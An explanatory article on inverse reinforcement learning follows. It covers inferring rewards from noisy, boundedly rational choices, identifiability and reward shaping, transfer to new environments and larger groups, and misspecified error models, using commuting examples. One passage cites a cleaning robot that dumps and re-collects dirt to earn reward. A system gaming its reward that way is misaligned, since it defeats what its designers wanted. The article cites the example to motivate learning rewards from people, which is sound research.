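# Inferring the preferences of boundedly rational agents and carrying them over to larger groups

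## What is inferred and what must carry over to a larger group

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The inferred preferences are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for those the agent likes better. Economists have studied a closely related problem, called discrete choice, since the 1960s. The typical study in both fields concerns one decision-maker who chooses well. Real decision-makers choose only roughly well, and their outcomes often depend on what other people choose. It is harder to infer preferences from a few agents who react to one another and then use those preferences for a much larger group.

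### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

At each junction, someone driving to work is in some *state*, which consists of a place, a time of day and a level of traffic. The driver picks an *action*, such as turning towards the bridge or staying on the ring road, and the action leads, partly by chance, to the next state. Each action in each state earns a *reward* r(s, a), which here might be minus the number of minutes the action takes. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so "at the fork, take the bridge four days in five" is part of a policy.

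Rewards arrive one after another, and the driver has to weigh later ones against earlier ones. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate. The driver wants a high expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a minute's delay ten junctions ahead counts for about a third of a minute's delay now.

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a lot of it. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that must merge on to a busy motorway. Recordings of earlier merges contain evidence of how a typical driver trades speed against safety, although nobody ever wrote that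 trade-off down.

### Choosing roughly well, alone and among others

Bounded rationality means choosing approximately well because attention, computation, information or foresight runs short. To learn anything from such choices, an observer needs a rule that connects values to mistakes. The usual one is *logit choice*, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ Q(s, b))

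Q(s, a) is the value of action a, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every available action b. The *precision* λ sets how strongly choices depend on differences in value. At λ = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and as λ grows it gets closer to always picking the best one. For any λ above zero, the agent is less likely to choose a worse action the more value it would lose by doing so. For example, a driver with λ = 0.2 per minute takes the bridge 55% of the time if it is one minute quicker and 88% of the time if it is ten minutes quicker.

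The same formula fits different explanations of the noise. The noise may come from bounded rationality, or from things the agent cares about and the observer cannot see. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the second explanation as the more common view in economics. The formula also does not cover every kind of imperfection. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning, so it is a poor fit for a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like.

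When several agents affect one another, each needs some expectation about what the others will do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. People in experiments often play far from equilibrium. In one game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. The first player can take $4 and leave $1. After a pass, the second can take $8 and leave $2. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but Goeree and colleagues report that first players in the laboratory did so less than 10% of the time.

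McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a looser standard. In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), each agent chooses noisily, for instance by the logit rule, and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. As the noise goes to zero, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### Why carry over a reward and not a policy

In an invented example, three colleagues drive to the same office at the same hour, each choosing between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge takes 10 minutes, plus 2 for every other car on it. The ring road always takes 20 minutes, regardless of traffic. Each driver's payoff is the negative of their travel time in minutes, and λ is 0.2. In the Nash equilibrium all three take the bridge and arrive in 14 minutes, whereas in the logit QRE each takes it with probability 80%.

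Now the office grows to thirty people. Carrying over the policy, 80% for the bridge, puts 24 cars on it, and each crossing takes 56 minutes. Nobody would keep that up for long. Carrying over the payoffs and the precision, and then solving for the equilibrium again with thirty drivers, gives a probability of 26%, or about eight cars. (A Nash equilibrium would have five or six.)

The 80% figure accurately described three drivers, but each of them was responding to only two other cars, so it holds no information about what to do with twenty-nine. A more sophisticated policy could depend on how many cars are already on the bridge, but the recordings would contain only small numbers. Arora and Doshi note that, for single agents, even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement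 Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a copied policy as tied to the dynamics in which it arose. For each driver, the other drivers are part of the dynamics, so changing the group size changes the environment.

The inferred reward may still fail to transfer to a larger group, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Villin and colleagues require demonstrations from sufficiently different environments before a reward transfers. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a coverage requirement, because a new environment changes which states agents end up in. For example, three drivers never produce a queue of twenty cars, so we cannot infer from their trips how much anyone dislikes waiting in one.

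Forecasters can sometimes do without inferring rewards. With records from offices of every size between three and thirty, one could fit a curve to the share of drivers on the bridge and read off the answer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that purely behavioural models can predict the effect of a change when past data contain enough variation of the right kind. Rewards are useful when they don't. Their example is Denmark, which had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data gave little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and computed new market equilibria under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Forecasters face the same lack of data when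 a group is larger than any on record.

### Four things that must survive the change of scale

The 26% figure assumes that the thirty drivers match the three in four ways. They have the same *reward* and the same *error model*, here the logit rule with λ = 0.2. They *anticipate one another* in the same way, with correct expectations about how noisily the others will choose. The *make-up of the population* is also the same, with no new kinds of driver. The table shows the results of solving the bridge example again for both group sizes, changing one assumption at a time.

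| What is different | Share on the bridge, 3 drivers | Share on the bridge, 30 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 26% |
| Reward: each other car costs a driver 1 point, not 2 | 84% | 41% |
| Error model: λ is 0.05, not 0.2 | 59% | 36% |
| Anticipation: each driver expects the others to toss a coin | 83% | 2% |
| Make-up: half of all drivers toss a coin themselves | 66% | 32% |

The anticipation row is the most worrying. In a group of three, drivers with correct expectations and drivers who think everyone else tosses a coin behave almost alike (80% against 83%), and a month of commuting data would not be enough to distinguish them. In a group of thirty, the first kind put eight cars on the bridge and the second kind fewer than one. The reward row shows a milder version of the same problem. A model can fit the small group about as well as its rival and still be badly wrong about the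 large one. The size of the error depends on the numbers chosen here, but the mechanism is general, because a term multiplied by the number of other agents barely matters when there are only two.

Each assumption can also fail separately. Two more cars may be a nuisance while twenty more are a reason to change jobs, in which case the reward is not linear in the number of cars. Keeping track of twenty-nine people is harder than keeping track of two, which might lower the precision. A driver who knows both colleagues' habits can forecast each colleague's choice, but with a crowd may predict from yesterday's traffic instead. Goeree and colleagues also note that noise which only spreads out choices in a simple decision can shift the whole distribution in a game, because everyone responds to everyone else's noise.

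Economists long avoided the question of a group's make-up. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalled that before the 1960s applied work usually treated a market as a scaled-up representative agent. *Homogeneity Bias*, a paper on populations of error-prone agents, instead assumes that members differ in how likely they are to choose badly, and three people are a small sample of that variety.

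### Predicting a group and acting on its behalf

Arora and Doshi distinguish two uses of an inferred reward. One is to predict another agent's behavior, such as the route a taxi driver will take. The other is to build a machine that pursues the same ends. For example, engineers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences from recorded flights and used those preferences to train a remotely controlled helicopter.

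With a group, the two uses can give different answers from the same reward. The prediction was that eight cars would take the bridge, which means the thirty drivers spend a total of 632 minutes on the road. A planner who counts everyone's minutes equally would send only three cars over, for a total of 582. Unlike the forecaster, the planner needs a rule for weighing one person's reward against another's and for deciding which three drivers get the bridge. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whose minutes matter more, because doubling all of a driver's rewards and halving that driver's λ leaves every choice unchanged.

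The source of the noise also matters. A logit formula that fits the data may be enough for a forecast, but a planner has to know whether the extra drivers crossed the bridge by mistake or to reach a nursery on the far bank. Steering them away from the bridge helps them only if they crossed by mistake.

AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want, involves both predicting what people will do and acting on their behalf. An automated car must predict how nearby drivers will behave, and an assistant that advises thousands of people must predict what happens when they all follow its advice. Acting on people's behalf is the older concern, because written objectives easily go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for each load of dirt it picks up, whose best policy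 is to dump the same dirt and pick it up again. The obvious alternative is to have the robot learn the reward from people, but without adopting their desires as its own. If it infers that a person wants coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself. The formal model includes only one human, and the paper mentions a group of humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

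### Two lineages

Economists' work on inferring preferences goes back to psychologists' work on noisy judgement. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Daniel McFadden took up the subject in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley needed a way to analyse where California's highway department chose to put its freeways. The result was the logit model of choice among separate options. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he wanted an "acid test" for the model and found one in BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use it. McFadden's model, fitted to choices among existing kinds of transport, predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. This is strong support for carrying preferences over, though to a new railway rather than to a larger population.

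John Rust extended the model in 1987 to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later options. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice. Machine-learning work began separately, when Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed which rewards make a given policy optimal and how to pick one of them.

Rawat and Rust describe how the two lines of research came together. In Rust's own model, people always choose the best option, but each option's value includes a random term that only they can see. If those terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, their choices look like logit choice to an outsider. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues, working on IRL, looked for the most random policy that still matched the observed behaviour on chosen features, such as distance or time, and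 arrived at the same formula. Economists attribute the randomness to reasons the observer can't see, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to the policy itself.

Economists mostly want to predict the effect of a change and judge whether people are better off, while machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward to train a machine on. Rawat and Rust cite Google Maps as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of. Its model, which has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

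Both lines of research started from the assumption that people optimise. Rawat and Rust doubt this, arguing that if a program can beat every human at chess, humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on telling whether such agents choose badly because they cannot optimise or because they have mistaken beliefs.

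## What one decision-maker's noisy choices reveal

A hypothetical driver reaches the same fork every morning, and an observer records which way the car goes. The observer already knows the discount factor, the form of the noise in the driver's choices and the *dynamics*, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, but not the reward. Much of the reward remains unknown if the observer sees the driver's choices on only one road layout, but the observer can learn nearly all of it from two layouts that differ enough.

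### From frequencies to rewards

The inversion starts with counting. If the driver takes the bridge on 73 mornings out of 100 and the ring road on 27, the estimated probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Next comes the *log-odds*, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Under logit choice both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = λ [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

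Here log(0.73/0.27) is 0.99, so the precision times the difference in value is about 1. If the choice at the fork doesn't affect later rewards, the difference in value is the difference in immediate reward.

But different values of λ and the reward can give the same product of 1. The bridge is worth 5 minutes to this driver if λ is 0.2 per minute, one minute if λ is 1, and 20 minutes if λ is 0.05. Recording more choices or observing a longer journey would not help, because making all the rewards larger and λ proportionally smaller leaves every λQ the same. Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, so choices identify the product of precision and reward but not the two factors.

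The product λr is enough to predict the same driver's choices on a new road layout, as long as λ stays the same. But we need to know λ and r separately to predict the effect of adding a known amount to the reward or subtracting it. Suppose each minute of travel reduces the driver's reward by one unit, and extra cars make the bridge 3 minutes slower. If λ is 0.2, the log-odds of crossing fall by 0.6, and the driver still crosses on 60% of mornings. If λ is 1, they fall by 3, and the driver crosses on only 12%.

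The estimate also has ordinary statistical error. The standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n p(1 − p)), which is 0.23 for these 100 mornings, or a little over a minute at λ = 0.2. If the driver had taken the bridge 99 times, the standard error would be about 1.0, or five minutes, because the estimate would depend on a single trip by the ring road.

Most choices have consequences later on, and Q contains those too. The *soft Bellman equation* links the value of an action to the values of the states it may lead to:

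Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = (1/λ) log Σ_b exp(λ Q(s, b))

V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing. (The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q in place of the logarithm, and the two agree as λ goes to infinity.) With this definition the logit rule becomes P(a | s) = exp(λ[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/λ) log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

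The observer can compute the logarithm from the notebook and already knows the probabilities in the sum. V is still unknown, because the notebook doesn't record how good it is to be at a given junction.

### Why noise helps

Preferences are easier to infer from noisy choices than from perfect ones. A perfect maximiser takes the better route to work every morning, whether it saves a second or an hour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe two kinds of reward that would explain such a driver's choices. One is a constant, which makes every action optimal. The other assigns any positive value to the observed action and zero to the rest. A noisy driver sometimes takes the worse route, but does so less often as the gap between the routes widens, so the frequency of these mistakes measures the gap.

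*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to decide which teacher to ask. The program learns a single reward, shared by all the teachers, from their choices between pairs of items. Each teacher chooses by the logit rule, and the program is given each teacher's precision. Barnett and colleagues proved that the program's estimate converges to the true reward if every precision is positive and finite. Answers are random when precision is zero, and they reveal only which item is better when it is infinite.

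They also ran a simulation with 21 teachers, whose precisions ranged from 0 to 4, and restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Over 100 questions, picking the teacher with the largest expected benefit worked better than always asking the most precise one. The program asked precise teachers first to learn which restaurants were better, then less precise ones to learn by how much.

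A single choice between two items carries information λ²p(1 − p) about the gap between their values to the decision-maker, where p is the probability of choosing the better item and λ measures how strongly the gap affects the choice. For a given gap, this information is largest when λ times the gap is about 2.4. At that point, the decision-maker picks the worse item about one time in twelve.

All of this requires the observer to know the precision, a requirement that Barnett and colleagues list as a limitation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) extends its results beyond logit noise to a wide family of choice rules. But the observer still has to know which rule applies, and a wrong error model can harm the inference more than any amount of noise.

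### Mistakes or unobserved tastes

The driver who takes the ring road on 27 mornings may be half asleep or have a parcel to drop off. The two explanations lead to the same formula for a single choice, but they differ over a sequence of choices because they imply different things about how the driver values having options later.

Rawat and Rust describe the difference in terms of Q. In the economists' model, the driver expects to have new private reasons at the next junction and to pick the best option in light of them. The logarithm in V(s) measures the value of being able to choose this way. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) also uses the logit formula for choices, but there the driver plans with the ordinary Bellman equation, as if all later choices would be perfect, and the model treats deviations as errors.

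In a hypothetical example, a driver reaches a fork on the way to the office. One side leads to a single road to the office, and the other leads to a junction with two. All three routes take equally long, λ is 0.2, and the trip is short enough that discounting is negligible. The driver picks each side half the time.

If the noise comes from mistakes, two equal roads are no better than one, and the even split means that the driver is indifferent between the junction and the single road. If the noise comes from private reasons, the junction is worth (1/λ) log 2, or 3.5 minutes, more than the single road, because some mornings suit one road and some the other. A driver who goes there only half the time must then dislike something on the way to it, by 3.5 minutes. Both accounts fit the notebook perfectly. If the city then closes one of the two roads beyond the junction, the driver keeps splitting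 evenly under the first account but heads for the junction only a third of the time under the second.

So the observer needs a view on where the noise comes from before carrying anything over. If it comes from mistakes, the observer should carry over the reward, and also the precision if the new task is about as hard as the old one. If it comes from private reasons, the observer has to carry over the whole distribution of those reasons and assume that each new option brings a new one. The difference can matter a great deal in larger groups, which often bring more options. With 29 equally good colleagues to share a car with instead of 2, the value of car-sharing rises by 13 minutes (at λ = 0.2) if the noise comes from private reasons, and stays the same if it comes from mistakes.

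Noise can also reflect the effort of learning about the options. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay in which a person learns the optimal amount, given the effort it takes, and then chooses by a logit-type rule. The precision of the choices then reflects how hard it is to learn more. The model covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences requires tracking what the person has learned so far.

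### What no amount of watching settles

Even with the precision and the source of the noise settled, V remains unknown. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

This works like a deposit that the driver pays on the way into each state and gets back on acting there. Along any route the payments and refunds cancel, except for the refund h(s₀) in the starting state, which the driver receives whatever happens next. Putting r′ into the soft Bellman equation raises V(s) and every Q(s, a) by h(s). The difference Q − V does not change, so the driver's choice probabilities stay the same. Researchers call this kind of change to the reward *potential shaping*.

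Cao and colleagues proved that shaping is the only ambiguity left within one environment. For every function v on the states, exactly one reward produces the observed choices and has v as its value function. Their counting argument makes this plausible. A grid with 100 positions and four moves at each has 400 unknown rewards. The observer sees four frequencies at each position, but they sum to one, so only three are independent, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of v for each position. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for continuous states and actions, in which the rewards of anything the agent never does are also undetermined.

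The simplest choice is to set v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward for each choice equal to the scaled logarithm of its frequency. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits the observed choices perfectly and treats the driver as someone who makes every choice for its own sake.

Shaping is harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose the bridge leads to the market district and the ring road to the harbour, all legs of the trip take equally long, and the driver takes the ring road 73% of the time. With λ = 0.2, going over the bridge and through the market is 5 minutes worse than the alternative. Perhaps the driver hates the bridge. Perhaps the driver hates the market. (Set h to −5 at the market and 0 everywhere else, and the first explanation turns into the other.)

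Now the city rebuilds the junctions so that the bridge leads to the harbour and the ring road to the market. A driver who hates the bridge still takes the ring road 73% of the time, while one who hates the market takes it 27% of the time. The observer cannot predict which way the traffic will go, even with a perfect fit to unlimited data from before the change.

The problem comes from writing the reward as a function of the state and the action. If the driver really hates the market but the observer blames the bridge, the inferred reward places the penalty for the market at the entrance to the bridge, and the penalty stays there even after the bridge stops leading to the market. A penalty applied where the driver actually arrives, and reversed when the driver leaves, would cancel out under any layout.

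To remove the ambiguity, economists often assume the reward of one action in every state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of serialised fiction, in which readers can always stop and stopping is assumed to earn zero reward. That seems reasonable for fiction, but Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind fits the data just as well as a right one and can lead to wrong predictions.

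Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on where the agent is, which would rule out hating the bridge as such. Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant that had two of its legs disabled after training. The ant failed completely when trained with a method that leaves the dynamics mixed into the reward. With a reward from a method that separates out the shaping term, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The proof behind that method covers only deterministic environments in which the reward depends on the state alone.

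### Two environments

A forecaster who has seen only the old layout cannot reliably predict what the driver will do at the rebuilt junctions, but an observer who sees both layouts can work out the driver's separate preferences. Let b be the number of minutes by which the driver prefers the ring road to the bridge, and m the number by which the driver prefers the harbour to the market. The old layout gives b + m = 5. If the driver splits evenly under the new one, then b − m = 0, so both are 2.5. These two values are enough to predict the driver's behaviour however the city connects these roads.

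Cao and colleagues proved in general that if an agent acts on the same reward in two environments that differ enough, its choices identify the reward up to a constant. The constant does not affect choices, since adding 10 to every reward favours no action. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments do not differ enough if shaping the reward in one can produce the same result as shaping it in the other. The environments can differ in the discount factor alone. For example, a patient driver and an impatient one with the same tastes on the same roads weigh the market differently against the bridge that comes before it.

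It is hard to check this condition directly, and Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can verify. Each environment has an unknown value for every state, so with |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. The observed choices supply linear equations for them, one for each state and action. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when

rank [ I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a ] = 2|S| − 1

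where the matrix stacks one such row of blocks for each action a, and T¹_a and T²_a contain the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. The rank counts the independent equations. It falls one short of the number of unknowns because of the constant.

The condition is easy to meet in some settings. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 attempts. In a grid with 100 positions, two environments were enough, one where moves went astray with probability 0.4 and another where they did so with probability 0.2.

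In other settings this requirement cannot be met. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments identifies the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. A driver may enjoy sunny days a great deal, but if she enjoys them equally on every road, her choice of road won't reveal it.

A forecaster may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues showed that a reward that fits an agent's behaviour in two environments must predict its behaviour correctly in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would narrow down the reward no further. Their example is a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. Even so, rewards that fitted firms with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 predicted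 investment correctly when the shocks were of size 0.6. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

This standard is more useful for anyone who wants to apply a reward in a new setting, where what matters is whether the remaining ambiguity affects behaviour. If the new environment is known, one can check this before collecting any data.

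### Environments that are barely different

A weakness of the rank condition is that it gives only a yes or no answer. In the bridge example, suppose the city rebuilds nothing, but a diversion swaps the two destinations on one morning in twenty, and the driver finds out only after choosing. This second environment gives b + 0.9m, which together with b + m determines both b and m in principle.

With 127 recorded mornings in each environment, the observer knows each of these sums to within about a minute (one standard error, at λ = 0.2). The standard error of m is 0.7 minutes if the second environment swaps the destinations every day, but 14 minutes if it swaps them one day in twenty. Reducing it from 14 to 0.7 would take 400 times as many mornings. Cao and colleagues warned about this in a remark.

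*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but a recovered reward can transfer badly. An agent earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and hardly any in the second, so it chooses more or less at random in both. An agent with the opposite reward would do the same, so the opposite reward fits the behavior in both environments almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.81, when the most any agent can earn is 10.

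Their remedy is to measure how different two environments are. For each environment, the possible shaping terms form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. *Principal angles* describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. The smallest is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The next one, θ₂, shows how close they come to sharing anything else. If the observed agents are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that using it in any new environment loses at most

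ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ depend on the form of the noise and the range of possible rewards. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound.

The test used a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Two simulated agents pursued the same goal, one in north wind and the other in east wind, and the reward recovered from their behavior was then tested in south wind. As expected, the reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, because stronger wind makes the two training environments less alike. This held for anywhere from a thousand to a million demonstrations.

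Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned in a single environment works approximately in new environments close to it, where "close" means that the largest principal angle is small. When two environments are nearly the same, it is safe to carry a reward from one to the other, but an observer learns very little from them about what would happen in a third.

The bounds are too loose to use as forecasts. For logit noise, the constant includes the factor exp(2Rλ/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and Rλ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. Still, it makes sense that the guarantee weakens as agents become more precise, for the same reason that 99 crossings out of 100 reveal so little about the size of a preference.

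### Choosing where to watch

If the choice of environments matters so much, an observer who can choose them should choose carefully. Villin and colleagues studied a learner who has a fixed list of environments and decides before each round where the agent will give its next demonstrations. They assume that the learner knows the precision and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The method is based on how much a small change in the reward would alter behaviour in each environment. Reward changes that would alter behaviour a lot are easy to detect there, while shaping would not alter it at all. The learner first cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, and from then on picks the environment expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

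Villin and colleagues proved that after the warm-up, ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks in proportion to d⋆d_U/(nm). Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations in each round, d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can together reveal, and d⋆ measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to what they reveal. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the loss. The formula does not depend on the number of environments on the list, whereas the corresponding guarantee for visiting them all in turn gets worse as the list grows. An environment outside the list has an additional loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it depends on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

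In one experiment, the list contained 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. An agent that cannot reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary squares.

Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations in environments from a list of ten, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" lists, all the environments differed strongly from one another. In the "unevenly diverse" lists, some were near-duplicates and others were distinct.

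| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing well matters most when the list is uneven, but the last two rows matter more for deciding what to carry over. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than a copy of the agent's policy. Only rewards learned in several environments showed the advantage usually claimed for inferred rewards, which is that they still work in a new environment when policies do not. A plausible explanation is that optimising a learned reward amplifies the effect of its errors, while a copied policy only repeats the agent's earlier behaviour.

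In all of these experiments the agents were simulated and followed the logit rule exactly, with the same reward everywhere, so the results show what is possible when the error model is right. Villin and colleagues find that assuming the wrong precision adds a loss proportional to how far the agent's behaviour is from what the learner takes to be optimal.

### Newcomers change the environment

Other drivers belong to the dynamics that each driver faces, much as a chess opponent's reply, in an example from Rawat and Rust, helps to determine the next position. In a group of N,

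P_N(s′ | s, a) = Σ_o P(o | s) P(s′ | s, a, o)

where o lists what the other N − 1 agents do and P(o | s) is the probability that they do it. When newcomers arrive, o gets longer and P_N changes, even if nobody touches the roads. Predicting one driver's behaviour in a larger group is therefore a case of transfer to new dynamics, and the results above apply to it.

Watching the same driver in groups of different sizes may separate a dislike of the bridge from a dislike of the cars on it, because each group size is a different environment. Watching the driver among colleagues with different habits may also help. Sizes that are far apart should help more than neighbouring ones. An office of 29 and an office of 30 are nearly the same environment, so it is fairly safe to carry a reward from one to the other but pointless to collect data in both.

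The theorems compare environments with the same states, and they don't help determine rewards in states that the agent never visits, such as a queue of twenty cars when there are only three drivers. Extending the reward to such a queue requires an assumption, for instance that each car adds the same two minutes.

One driver among three has a real effect on traffic, but one among thousands has almost none, so to that driver the city's traffic is like the weather. The driver's choice of road then doesn't reveal how much they dislike a crowded city, apart from the time lost on any particular road. Missing this dislike doesn't harm a forecast of who takes the bridge, but it could ruin a forecast of who moves away.

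The most serious difficulty is that the formula for P_N takes the other agents' behaviour as given. Newcomers respond to the traffic they find, which includes the driver whose choices the forecaster wants to predict. The new dynamics therefore depend on the choices being predicted and cannot be derived from any theorem about a single agent.

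## When the assumed model of errors is wrong

Watching a driver on several road layouts reveals the driver's preferences only if the observer knows how those preferences turn into choices. In practice observers have to assume a model of this process, usually logit choice. But people also make systematic errors, such as neglecting distant consequences or overestimating their control over chance events. If the assumed model leaves out such an error, the observer will mistake it for a preference.

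### A short-sighted driver who looks patient

A hypothetical driver who cares only about travel time chooses each morning between the bridge and the ring road. The ring road takes 10 minutes longer on the first leg and saves 16 on the second, so it is 6 minutes quicker overall. But the driver is short-sighted and gives each leg half the weight of the one before (γ = 0.5). The ring road therefore looks 2 minutes worse to the driver, because −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2. With λ = 0.2 per minute, the driver takes the bridge on 60% of mornings.

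The observer assumes a patient driver, with γ = 1. A patient driver who cared only about travel time would take the bridge on 23% of mornings, so the observer concludes that this driver must like something about the bridge, perhaps the view. A liking worth 8 minutes explains the 60% exactly, since −10 + 16 − 8 = −2. More mornings of data on the same trip will support the same conclusion.

The driver then changes jobs, and the new trip has five legs. The ring road still takes 10 minutes longer on the first leg but now saves 8 minutes on each of the other four. The short-sighted driver values this at −10 + 8 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = −2.5 minutes and keeps taking the bridge on most mornings. The observer computes −10 − 8 + 32 = 14 minutes in favour of the ring road and expects the driver to take it almost every morning.

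| Trip | Bridge, actual short-sighted driver | Bridge, inferred patient driver who likes the view |
|---|---|---|
| Original trip | 60% | 60% |
| The 16-minute saving comes one leg later | 77% | 60% |
| Five legs | 62% | 6% |
| Original trip, with 20 minutes of extra traffic on the second leg after the bridge | 17% | 3% |

The last row shows how the same error could make a forecast for a larger group wrong if newcomers cause delays further along the route. It leaves out any reaction by the other drivers. The second row shows a way to catch the error. Observing a hundred mornings on each of the first two trips would usually be enough to tell the two drivers apart, but only if the observer had considered short-sightedness.

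*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar case in a simulated grid with one reward at the bottom and another at the top. A person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes logit choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

### Any reward fits, given the right planner

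Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality, including any short-sightedness. The observer sees the agent's policy, π = p(R), and wants to know R.

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the policy perfectly, in every state. Even then, every possible reward is compatible with the policy, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into that policy. They construct three pairs that work for any agent. Applied to a driver who always takes the ring road, they are:

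- The driver has no preferences at all (the reward is 0 everywhere), and the planner produces the same route whatever the reward.
- The driver earns 1 for each turn they actually make and 0 for any other, and the planner picks whatever earns the most immediately.
- The driver earns −1 for each turn they actually make and 0 for any other, and the planner picks whatever earns the least immediately.

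A fourth construction starts from a sensible explanation and reverses the sign of both parts. The behaviour of a driver who seems to want to arrive early and to be fairly good at it also fits a driver who wants to arrive late and is very bad at it.

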